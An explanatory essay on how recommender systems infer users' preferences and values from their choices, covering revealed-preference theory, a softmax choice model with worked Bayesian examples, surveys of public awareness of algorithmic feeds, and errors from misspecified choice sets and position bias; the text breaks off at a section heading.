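# Learning preferences from people who do not know an AI is shaping their choices

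## Inferring values from choices, and what people may not know

Recommender systems are programs that select, filter and order what people see on social media, streaming services, news sites and shops. Here, "mediating algorithm" means any software that selects, orders, prices or words the options in front of a person, including recommenders, search engines, pricing software and chatbots. Most of these programs also learn. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe a recommender's job as estimating what users are likely to value, ranking the options and deciding which ones become visible, using clicks, purchases, ratings and watch time as evidence. Estimating a person's preferences or values from such evidence is called value inference. It is complicated because the software making the estimates also arranges the situation in which people choose, and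 many of them do not know this.

A woman on a train opens a video app and watches three clips to the end, each about restoring an old house. A program picked all three from many thousands. It records the completed views, raises its estimate of her interest in restoration and queues similar clips for the next day. An advertiser might go further and infer from the same record that she cares about craftsmanship. That may be true, but she may also have watched because the clips came next or because they made sense with the sound off. She may believe that everyone on the app sees the same clips.

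### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

Economists have long argued about inferring what she wants from what she watched. Revealed preference is the assumption that a person prefers what they choose from the available options. It comes from Paul Samuelson's 1938 article *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a good gives. By the 1930s the most modern theorists had dropped utility as a psychological quantity and worked instead with indifference, meaning the combinations of goods a shopper would find equally good. Samuelson objected that traces of the utility concept survived in their analysis. He argued that nobody can observe indifference by introspection any better than utility, and that it is circular to justify assumptions about indifference by the plausible buying patterns they lead to. According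 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), he proposed defining preference by choice and leaving out mental states altogether. The theory then requires only that choices be consistent. Under the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a person who picks X when Y is available must never pick Y and reject X from another set that contains both.

*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) cites a reading on which Samuelson's use of the theory changed. In 1938 he aimed to derive the theory of demand without unobservable quantities, but by 1948 he was using revealed preference to reconstruct an individual's tastes from purchases. The later use is much closer to what a recommender does. Neither use was a theory of what is good for people. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that nothing in the article "touches upon at any point the problem of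 welfare economics", except by exposing confusion in the older theory. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) opens its critique with that warning.

The best-known objection came from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people's choices can differ from their preferences. If choice defines preference, nobody can ask whether a choice reflected what the chooser preferred, yet that question often makes sense. One case Sen discusses is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each pick Dove or Hawk. In the version Lehtinen uses, two Doves get 3 each and two Hawks get 2 each, while a Hawk facing a Dove gets 4 and the Dove gets 1. Hawk scores higher whatever the other player does, so both pick Hawk and end up with 2. An observer who concluded that they wanted this outcome would be wrong, because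 both prefer getting 3 each but neither can bring that about alone. Edelman gives similar examples, such as a person who opens a social media account because finding a job now requires one.

In a simpler case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl and eats nothing. She would have taken the apple if the bowl had also held an orange. Her choices violate the Weak Axiom, although she likes apples just as much in both situations.

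Some economists still defend the strict view. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics does not address mental processes, which is workable for someone who only wants to forecast sales. Critics of this view, including Hausman (2012), treat preferences as states of mind and choices as actions that depend on both preferences and beliefs. Which degree a student picks, for example, depends on what she thinks it will lead to. The critics' position seems stronger when the goal is to learn what a person cares about rather than to predict what she will click next. It also explains why ignorance matters so much here, since a false belief about where the options came from can change a person's choice without changing her preference.

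### Preference and value

A preference is a person's ranking of options, whether or not a given choice reflects it. A value is what the person would endorse as important on reflection. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition from the design literature, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Preferences and values can conflict. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe someone who enjoys a film but wishes that she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. She prefers the film but would prefer not to, and a record of completed views shows only the first preference.

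Edelman distinguishes values from mere means by asking whether you would let a clone do something for you if the results were the same. A driver would let the clone watch the road, because the driver only wants to avoid a crash. Someone who has decided to be honest with her friends would probably not let the clone be honest for her, because she regards honesty as part of a good friendship. Edelman counts only the second kind of commitment as a value, and he would give extra weight to choices that express one.

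He does acknowledge the case for revealed preferences, though. They are fine-grained, capture the trade-offs people actually make, and don't require anyone to be introspective or eloquent. Overriding them also invites paternalism, since somebody has to decide which choices don't count. He admits that his own method requires more from people and is harder to verify, so a company with a billion users will use clicks instead.

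### The choice rule

Researchers who build learning systems have turned revealed preference into a formula. They use "reward" for a number that measures how good an outcome is by the person's own lights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observed that many kinds of behaviour fit one pattern: a demonstration, a comparison, even switching a robot off, can all count as a choice the person makes, often implicitly, in light of the reward. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, set out the rule that goes with this. In simplified form:

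P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

C is the choice set, the options the person was actually choosing among, and c is the one she picked, with reward r(c). The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, so every option gets a positive score and better options get disproportionately larger ones. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns it into a probability. β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is large.

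With two options worth 2 and 1, and β = 1, the scores are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72. The better option has probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Under this rule, people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake, so a single such choice is weak evidence that they value it more.

Since β and the rewards enter the formula only as a product, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a careless person with strong tastes from a careful person with mild ones. The formula also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives, or Luce's axiom. The example of Erna's apple violates this axiom. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022), which proposes a recommender built on this kind of model, concedes that the axiom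 might not always hold and calls this a general problem for theories of discrete choice.

The rule predicts choices from rewards. To infer rewards from choices, a learner can use Bayes' rule, which says that the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of what happened if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the app's designers consider two hypotheses about the woman on the train, equally likely at the start. In the first, restoration clips are worth 2 to her and football clips 1; in the second, the numbers are reversed. Suppose also that she could choose either kind of clip each time. With β = 1, the probability that she picks a restoration clip is 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each restoration view multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 2.72. After three such views, the odds are about 20 to 1, and the probability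 of the first hypothesis has risen from 50% to 95%.

Three clips watched on a train are weak evidence for a figure of 95%, partly because it is unclear what she was choosing when she watched them. In Freedman and colleagues' model, a "grounding function" converts a choice into the outcomes whose rewards the learner estimates. For a feed, someone has to decide that finishing a clip means enjoying its topic. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) points out that people form preferences over features of items rather than the items themselves, so she may have liked the presenter instead.

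The calculation also rests on three assumptions that the number 95% conceals.

1. The learner knows the choice set. If the queue held nothing but restoration clips, and she never considered closing the app, both hypotheses predicted her three views with certainty and the estimate should have stayed at 50%.
2. Her preference is stable. Multiplying the odds treats the views as three readings of one fixed quantity. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that recommenders trained for long-run results have an incentive to manipulate what users prefer, and that even short-sighted ones can cause undesirable shifts.
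3. Her behaviour does not depend on the learner. She has to watch as she would if no program were recording or responding. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of models that affect what they predict, gives digital platforms as an example: the deployed model influences consumption and so changes the data.

### Four kinds of unawareness

Not knowing about the algorithm can mean several different things, and they do different damage.

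A user who is unaware of selection does not know that an algorithm picked or ordered the options. The woman on the train may think her queue is whatever people posted that day. This puts at risk the assumption that the learner has the correct set of options she chose from. She has no reason to look for clips the program left out, but a learner with access to the whole catalogue may treat them as clips she rejected. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this error with a shopper who never notices the cheaper packet of peanuts.

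People who are unaware of learning don't know that the system records their behaviour and infers preferences from it. Schnabel (2020) notes that recommenders collect clicks, hovering and scrolling passively, which leaves people little control over what they contribute. This ignorance partly helps to satisfy the third assumption, that behaviour does not depend on the learner, because a person who doesn't know about the learning cannot change her behaviour to influence it. Her clicks fit the assumption better than those of a user who skips a clip to keep the topic out of tomorrow's feed. But a system designed for users who deliberately train their feeds will mistake her idle viewing for an instruction.

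Someone can know that a system records her behaviour without knowing its purpose, meaning what it infers or what goal it pursues. She may think a like merely thanks the person who posted the clip, or that the app's goal is her enjoyment when it is actually minutes watched. This threatens the third assumption too, because she is adjusting her behaviour to a mistaken idea of the system. The real goal also affects what people choose. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, elicited subjects' preferences before giving them choice tasks through personalised recommendation algorithms. When the algorithm optimised for the user's utility alone, subjects chose alternatives with higher expected value. Someone who saw only the choices, and did not know which algorithm was used, could mistake the algorithm's goal for the subject's taste.

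Last, a user who is unaware of influence does not notice that the system is changing her choices, opinions or tastes, so her preferences can't be assumed to be stable. After a month of restoration clips, the woman may sincerely want an old house, and her clicks will then be accurate evidence of a preference the feed helped to produce. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders can influence who their users are by directing their attention. This influence isn't necessarily bad. Ashton and Franklin point out that people welcome some changes in their tastes, and that only their preferences about their own preferences can distinguish the welcome changes from the unwelcome ones. A person can understand that her feed is personalised and still miss its effect on her.

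### Whether satisfying preferences justifies a recommender

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) reject a reply that designers could make to all of this, that the estimates are rough but people still get more of what they want. They describe the usual view in the research literature as being that recommenders estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. This justifies recommenders only if satisfying those preferences makes people better off. That assumption is a theory of welfare, and Khosrowi and Beck contend that the field has never worked one out and has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. They say researchers instead appeal vaguely to old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They question whether recommenders have genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences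 at all, and they call for an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing foundations.

The charge concerns the justification, so a recommender could still benefit its users even if its designers had no sound reason to say it does. But the missing justification has practical consequences. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives an example from collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what similar users chose. Two people who visit the same places may weigh the journey against the enjoyment differently, so a suggestion that suits one can be a wasted trip for the other. According to the paper, ranking by such signals without a theory of welfare may amplify the biases in people's choices through feedback loops.

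*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists and philosophers may rely on theories of welfare that count only informed preferences, though it grants that serious conceptual and practical difficulties remain. Behavioural economists have a related idea called "preference purification", which means correcting people's actual preferences for mistakes before using them as a guide to welfare. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above*, there is no explicit consensus on what the purified preferences are supposed to be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake, instead of with preferences.

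Of these, the informed version requires the least change to what recommenders already do, and it is probably their best available defence. But it covers a feed only to the extent that its users are informed, and a woman who thinks everyone sees the same three clips doesn't know something fairly basic about how the feed works.

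## How many people know that an algorithm selects what they see

Like the woman on the train, many people think everyone on the app sees the same clips, but nobody has a good count of them. Since 2015, studies have put the share of people who don't know about the algorithm, don't understand it or don't notice it at about 40% to 64%. The studies measured different things, and one of the best known hardly concerns feeds.

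### Facebook in 2015

In 2015 Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. All but one used the site every day. To find out indirectly whether people knew that Facebook filtered the News Feed, its main list of posts, the interviewers asked them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story. They then asked whether the story would appear in the person's own feed, and whether the person had ever missed posts they wanted to see, and why. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know about the filtering. They expected to see Sarah's story, and if they missed a friend's post they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

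The question's great strength is that it gives participants little hint of the answer, but the sample is weak. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this one was not random. The researchers filled quotas for gender, age, race and socioeconomic status, and 21 of the 40 participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois.

Eslami and colleagues then showed participants two columns, one with every post from their friends and one with the posts Facebook had shown them. Some participants who hadn't known about the algorithm had drawn conclusions about their friends from the missing posts. Seven had assumed that friends whose posts they didn't see never posted. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and others believed a friend had chosen not to share things with them because they weren't close.

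Such mistakes also affect the data a learning system uses. One participant, seeing a hidden post for the first time, said they would have written something supportive. A program that counts replies would have had no evidence that this participant cared about the friend. When participants could re-sort their friends into those the feed should show mostly, sometimes or rarely, they moved 43% of them on average, but they moved only 17% of individual stories between "shown" and "hidden". The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since three categories leave more room for disagreement than two, but the feed still had a large share of friends in the wrong category.

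Two to six months later, the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. Of these, 25 said they had changed how they used Facebook, and 21 of them had begun trying to influence what the feed showed. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant had quit the site. These results are self-reported by the three quarters of participants who replied, and there was no control group.

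The 15 people who already knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven reasoned that with so many posts there had to be a filter. The aware group opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the unaware group, and all of them posted as well as read. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reached. Number of friends and years of membership made no noticeable difference, so just looking at a filtered feed, even for years, doesn't seem to teach people that it is filtered.

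Rader and Gray studied the same feed in the same year, and IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm* discusses the two studies together. Rader and Gray asked people directly whether the News Feed shows every post their friends create, and let them answer in their own words. The replies contained a wide range of beliefs about what the feed does and why. This question suggests more strongly than the one about Sarah that some posts might be missing, so the two studies need not find the same level of awareness.

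People who know about the filter can still be wrong about how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* reports interviews with 40 Facebook users that found ten "folk theories", or users' own explanations of how the feed chooses posts. Eslami and colleagues mention users who blocked new mothers because they thought these friends posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because they were popular with other users. A system that took the block as evidence about the friendship would be learning from the user's mistake about how the feed works.

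### Surveys of whole populations

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,413 adult Facebook users in May and June 2018. Its report, *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, found that 53% said they did not understand why the feed included certain posts and not others. 14% thought ordinary users had a lot of control over the feed, and 28% thought they had none.

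The two studies measured different kinds of ignorance, so the drop from 62.5% to 53% is not evidence of progress. Pew told people in its question that the feed leaves posts out, and someone can know that without knowing how Facebook decides which ones.

A Pew survey from January 2019, cited in IAMCR's *Managing Algorithms*, found that 74% of respondents did not know Facebook kept a list of their "ad preferences", the interests it had assigned to them for advertising. This is the highest figure in any of these surveys, but it measures awareness that Facebook learns about its users rather than awareness that an algorithm selects what they see.

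The best evidence on a whole population comes from Norway. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer*, report two web-panel surveys, weighted to match the Norwegian population, with 1,558 respondents in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018. Respondents rated their familiarity with the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and content, with examples such as Spotify and YouTube. The share reporting no awareness fell from 58.2% to 40.6%. In 2018, another 20.8% reported low awareness, and only 12.4% reported high or very high awareness.

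The data do not explain so large a change in two years. Gran and colleagues suspect it came from publicity around the EU's new data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, and around the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. They also acknowledge two problems with their question. Some people know what an algorithm does but don't know the word, which would make unawareness look more common than it is, while others overstate what they know, which would have the opposite effect.

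*Awareness of Algorithmic Selection and Attitudes in Switzerland* asks about people's experience instead of using the word "algorithm". Among Swiss internet users, 66% felt that they saw content similar to what they had looked at before, and 54% had the impression that search results had been sorted specifically for them. A large minority had no such impression, although some of them may have been right that their own search results were not personalized.

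### The figures from 2025 and 2026

The most widely reported recent number is 64%, but news outlets have given it opposite meanings. It comes from a survey of 3,975 US adults from a probability-based panel, which the polling company Gallup ran with Telescope between November 26 and December 4, 2024. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025) reports that 64% said they used products with AI in them, while Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) reports that nearly two thirds did not realise they used such products.

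Axios is right. In the release from Gallup (2025), 36% of Americans said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99% had used at least one of six common ones. The 64% are those who did not report using AI. Telescope is not a neutral sponsor. Tech Brew calls it a nonprofit, and *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) calls it an AI investor. In the release, Telescope says it "bets on products and people" and builds products to address the effects of new technology.

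Even read correctly, the 64% doesn't show that most Americans are unaware of selection. The six products included weather and navigation apps as well as streaming services, shopping sites and social media. Ellyn Maese, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that people were confused about "what is just a computer program versus what is truly AI". A person may know that Netflix picks films for her without thinking of that as AI. Jones reports that most respondents recognised AI in voice assistants such as Siri, but fewer recognised it in maps, weather and streaming.

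The word has since become more familiar. In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and 96% said they knew at least a little about AI. When asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, around one in ten named robots and science fiction, and 3 to 4% named search engines. Feeds and recommendations are not among the common answers the report describes. So even though nearly everyone has heard of AI, many people could still be unaware that it shapes their feeds.

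It can be hard to tell when AI is involved. In the same survey, six in ten said they read the AI summaries above search results, three in ten said they didn't, and one in ten could not say. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. But people who worry about their data may still not know that a chatbot can record what they tell it, infer things about them and adapt its answers. Researchers have measured people's use and distrust of chatbots much better than their awareness that chatbots personalise answers.

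For *Growing up online* (2025), Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, surveyed 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain in July 2025, so the results don't cover adults. Given the statement "On social media, I don't notice algorithms shaping my feed", 42% agreed, 26% disagreed and 32% were neutral.

Euroconsumers takes this as a sign of "little awareness" that algorithms are present. That seems too strong, because the statement itself says that algorithms shape the feed. A teenager who agrees with it may know about the algorithm but not think about it while scrolling. In the same survey, 57% of the teenagers said algorithms made them spend more time on social media than they wanted, and 89% found it useful for apps to ask minors about their interests instead of tracking them.

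*When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) gives a very different impression. Its 348 respondents, US adults aged 18 to 25 recruited through the paid survey platform Prolific, averaged 3.99 out of 5 for awareness and knowledge of algorithms. They rated how aware they were of statements such as "Algorithms are used to recommend content to me on social media", from "not aware at all" to "completely aware". The scale presents every statement as fact and includes no false ones to detect people who overstate their awareness. Someone who first learned a fact from the questionnaire can still give herself a 4. The score therefore shows little more than that these young adults find the idea familiar.

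Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2025), in *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, surveyed 990 US adult social media users to find what is associated with algorithmic awareness, not to estimate how many people have it. People who rated their internet literacy higher were also more aware of algorithmic curation, and awareness predicted passive engagement. Since recommenders learn much from passive behaviour, their data may come disproportionately from people who know an algorithm is at work. The study can't show which of these factors influences which.

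### What the questions measure

Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, found that research on people's understanding of algorithms was expanding rapidly without a cohesive framework. The numbers above bear this out. Sorted by the four kinds of unawareness, they look like this:

| Study | Main result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Eslami and colleagues | 62.5% thought the feed was unfiltered | Selection |
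| Gran and colleagues | 40.6% reported no awareness in 2018 | Selection, if they knew the word |
| Euroconsumers | 42% don't notice algorithms | Selection, while scrolling |
| IAMCR, citing Pew | 74% did not know of the ad-preferences list | Learning |
| Pew Research Center | 53% did not understand why posts appear | Purpose, in part |
| Chung | Average of 3.99 out of 5 | Selection, learning and purpose combined |
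| Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch | Awareness rises with internet literacy | Selection; no share of unaware people |
| Gallup | 64% did not report using AI | Mostly the meaning of "AI" |

Rader and Gray also asked about selection. Chung asked the most about purpose, including whether platforms use algorithms to get people to click and to serve their business interests, but she reports only an average for the whole scale, not separate results for these items.

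Researchers have hardly measured unawareness of influence, and a questionnaire is a poor tool for it. The 57% of teenagers who blame algorithms for their screen time have, by their own account, noticed an influence. People who were influenced without noticing would answer "no", and so would people who were not influenced at all. To tell these two groups apart, a researcher has to compare what people report with what actually changed. Eslami's study offers limited evidence of such unawareness, in the participants who had misjudged their friendships. The feed had changed what they believed about people close to them, and they had attributed this to the friends.

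The surveys also mix up three levels of knowledge that matter differently for value inference: knowing that algorithms exist, knowing what a particular one does, and having that in mind when choosing. The choice rule depends on the last, because it concerns which options a person thinks she has when she chooses. The woman on the train could score 5 on Chung's scale at her desk and still choose among three restoration clips that evening without considering that an algorithm had selected them. Only the Euroconsumers item comes close to measuring this, and it relies on teenagers to report what they fail to notice. The share of choices people make without thinking about the algorithm is therefore probably higher than the share of people who have never heard of it.

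### Who is less aware

In Norway in 2018, awareness of algorithms varied by age, education and gender. Among people aged 50 and over, 59.7% reported no awareness, compared with 25.7% of those aged 30 to 49 and 26.8% of those aged 15 to 29. The figure was 46.2% for people without higher education and 23.9% for those with a long university degree. It was 47.9% for women and 33.5% for men, a gap that had widened since 2016. Gran and colleagues caution, however, that men may be quicker to claim knowledge.

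Other surveys found similar differences by age and education. In Pew's 2018 survey, 38% of Facebook users aged 50 and over said they understood the feed well, compared with 59% of those under 30. Less educated Swiss respondents were less likely to think their search results had been sorted for them. Eder and Sehl, in *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?*, surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the UK in January 2021 and found that awareness of news personalisation differed by age, gender, political interest and platform.

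Heavy use is a less reliable guide to who knows. The aware participants of 2015 used Facebook heavily, and Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that regular internet users were more likely to be aware of AI in their lives. But Chung found that young adults who used social media more scored lower, as did those who were more conservative, while age, gender, income and education made no significant difference. She suggests that people who grew up with feeds take them for granted, in which case the problem won't disappear as younger generations replace older ones.

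These differences in awareness affect whose values a system is most likely to misread. If the system treats clips it never showed a user as clips she rejected, the error is worse when she believes she has already seen everything. In Norway, far more people over 50 than under 30 are likely to believe this. Because the errors fall repeatedly on older and less educated people, they don't cancel out across users, and the system's estimates of these people's tastes depend more on what it happened to show them.

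However, people who are less aware of the selection may also be less aware that the system learns from them, and so less likely to steer it with their clicks. Among Facebook users aged 65 and over, 19% told Pew that they had tried to influence their feed, compared with 46% of those under 50. An older user's clicks may therefore be a more straightforward response to the options in front of her, even though the system models less accurately what she thinks those options are.

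## Errors that come from hidden selection of options

A program can misread a person's preferences simply because it is wrong about which options she had. Freedman and colleagues call this choice set misspecification. In their example, a shopper buys peanuts in flashy packaging and overlooks a cheaper pack that holds more. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, likes paying more and wants fewer peanuts, although her purchase is evidence of none of these.

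Nobody hid the cheap pack from her, but a feed does leave options out. It can leave out the same ones every day, so the mistake can recur with every choice a person makes.

### A feed without reports

Suppose an app has short clips, celebrity gossip and news reports, but its algorithm shows one user only clips and gossip. The program that learns from her choices starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, a report is worth 2 to her, a clip 1 and gossip 0. Under hypothesis 2, a clip is worth 2, a report 1 and gossip 0. She picks clips seven times and gossip three times.

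With β = 1, the exponential choice rule gives these probabilities for a single choice:

| Options the program assumes | Clip, hypothesis 1 | Clip, hypothesis 2 | Gossip, hypothesis 1 | Gossip, hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips and gossip (the truth) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Clips, gossip and reports | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

With the true choice set, each clip multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 2 by 88.1/73.1, or 1.205, and each piece of gossip multiplies them by 11.9/26.9, or 0.443. Seven clips and three pieces of gossip give 1.205⁷ × 0.443³, which is about 0.32, so hypothesis 2 has a probability of about 24%. Hypothesis 1 is more likely because seven clips in ten is close to the 73% it predicts and well below the 88% that hypothesis 2 predicts.

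Now suppose the program wrongly assumes that she could have picked reports, so it counts every clip she picks as a rejection of a report. Gossip becomes uninformative because its probability is 9.0% under both hypotheses, and each clip multiplies the odds for hypothesis 2 by 2.72. After seven clips, the odds are about 1,097 to 1, and hypothesis 2 has a probability of 99.9%.

More data would make this worse. If hypothesis 1 is true, about 73 of her first 100 choices will be clips. The program would then assign hypothesis 1 a probability of more than 99.9% if it used the true choice set, but would assign hypothesis 2 a probability of almost 100% if it used the wrong one.

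The absence of reports is still a warning sign, because even under hypothesis 2, a person who could pick reports should do so about a quarter of the time, and the chance of seeing none in ten choices is only 6%. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this poor fit. It only compares the given hypotheses with each other, and hypothesis 1 makes the missing reports even less likely. A separate check is needed to see whether either hypothesis fits the data.

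### Which mistakes do the most damage

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulations. They built four maps of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava, on which a robot starts in the top left corner and can reach a goal in the bottom right. The reward depends on how much lava the robot crosses, whether it reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. A simulated human knows the weight of each factor and demonstrates the best path in her choice set. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from her demonstration, once assuming her true choice set and once assuming a wrong one, and plans a route from each estimate.

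Regret is the difference in true reward between the two routes, and it is negative when the wrong assumption happens to lead to a better route. Freedman and colleagues sorted the errors by whether the robot missed options the human had, assumed options the human lacked, or did both, and by whether the best option was available to the human.

| Options the robot assumes | Could the human pick the best one? | Mean regret |
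|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

Each row averages 24 runs. The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the route much. The mean of 0.228 has a standard deviation of 0.64, so with 24 runs it is hard to distinguish from zero. The mean of 2.059 comes from a few runs with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

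The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly, as Freedman and colleagues prove they must. Swapping the human's choice set with the one the robot assumes turns an error of the first kind into an error of the second kind with the opposite regret. The proof requires that the human would pick the same option from either set and that each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order.

A feed is unlikely to meet either condition. A program that mistakes the catalogue for the choice set always assumes too many options, so its errors don't cancel out. And a user who likes reports best would choose differently if she could see them. If hypothesis 2 is true, the example of clips and reports belongs in the second row, and the mistake happens to help, because the program puts 99.9% on the truth instead of 24%. If hypothesis 1 is true, the example belongs in the fourth row. Freedman and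 colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume a large choice set, because this makes the disasters in the last row rarer. That may be good advice for a robot watching demonstrations, but for a feed it can lead the program to count hidden items as rejected.

In the last row, the robot can infer the opposite of what the human prefers. The human has only bad paths to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set leaves out the path she rejected and includes shorter paths with less lava, which she could not take. Her choice is the worst in that set, so the robot infers that she wants long paths through lava. Something similar could happen on the app if a user had to choose between gossip and an advertisement, and the program left out the advertisement but counted reports she never saw. Gossip would be the better of her two options but the worst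 of those the program counted, so the program could infer that she likes gossip most.

The omitted option can be one that the human could physically take. On a fifth map, the simulated human considered only paths that end at the goal, because people tend to think a goal is where one stops. The robot also counted one path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and that path alone was enough to produce a regret of 0.666.

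### When the program knows what it showed

Most platforms can log what they display, and a program that uses the log as its choice set gets the 24% right. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes two ways a platform's earlier recommendations distort its data, a problem known as exposure bias. Some items appear more often than others, and some tend to appear next to strong competitors. According to the paper, earlier research found that modeling users' choices among the displayed options can effectively reduce both distortions.

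Even an accurate log can't record what the user believes about the list. Two people might like reports equally and both have a search box on their screens. One knows that the feed leaves things out, so she searches. The other thinks she has seen everything posted that day, so she has no reason to search. If the program treats searches as a sign of interest, it will infer that only the first cares about reports.

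People also misread absences, like the Facebook users who thought their friends had stopped posting. If a user stops writing to a friend because she was never shown his posts, the program can't identify that reason from its log, even if the log correctly marks the posts as never shown.

The order of the list can mislead her too, and researchers who study search engines have examined this problem most closely.

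### Correcting for position

People look more often at the top of a list than at the bottom, so items near the top collect more clicks whether or not people like them better. This is position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model in which someone clicks on a result if she looks at it and finds it relevant. The chance that she looks depends only on the position. If the program knows that chance, called the propensity, it can correct for it by inverse-propensity weighting:

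estimated interest = (1/N) × Σ (clickᵢ / pᵢ), summing over N displays of the item

Here clickᵢ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that she looked at the item. Suppose the app displays a clip at the top of the list and a report further down to 1,000 people. All of them look at the clip and 300 click on it, while 12% look at the report and 60 click on it. The clip gets five times as many clicks as the report. After weighting, the clip's estimate is 300/1,000, or 30%, and the report's is (60/0.12)/1,000, or 50%.

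The correction works because an interested person who looks with probability p contributes 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1 whatever the value of p. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranking program that did not correct for position bias hardly improved with more clicks, while the weighted version approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance ratings.

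To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues ran an experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. They used the ratio of the same article's click rates at different positions to estimate how much less often people looked at lower results. The lowest estimate was about 12% of the rate at the top.

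Without such swaps, a program may not be able to tell an item's appeal from the effect of its position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) discusses the finding that a popular kind of model gets worse when it is trained on clicks from rankings that are better at putting relevant items first. One explanation is that the best item is always at the top, so the data can't show whether people click on it because it is good or because it is first. The paper also finds that the ranking that produced the clicks can do further harm when the model of clicking is wrong.

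The same weighting applies when users decide which data the program receives. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare a recommendation to a drug that only some patients receive. They tested the method on a complete set of true film ratings, revealing about 5% of them and making high ratings likelier to appear, as they are in real data. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to many films that deserved one. Its true average error was 0.102 stars, but the unweighted estimate was 0.011, because people seldom rate films they dislike and so few of the mistakes appeared in the revealed ratings. A better set of predictions had a true error of 0.026 and an unweighted estimate of 0.173. The unweighted method therefore ranked the worse predictions higher, while weighting recovered both errors correctly. The researchers knew the propensities in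 this test because they had set them.

A program can also get the propensities wrong without detecting the error. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that routine engineering practices, such as splitting a system into modules, make programs fail to use information they have. Suppose the app shows reports mainly in the evening, when people have more time to read. If the learning module doesn't use the time of day, it will overestimate how much people like reports.

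### When people trust the top of the list

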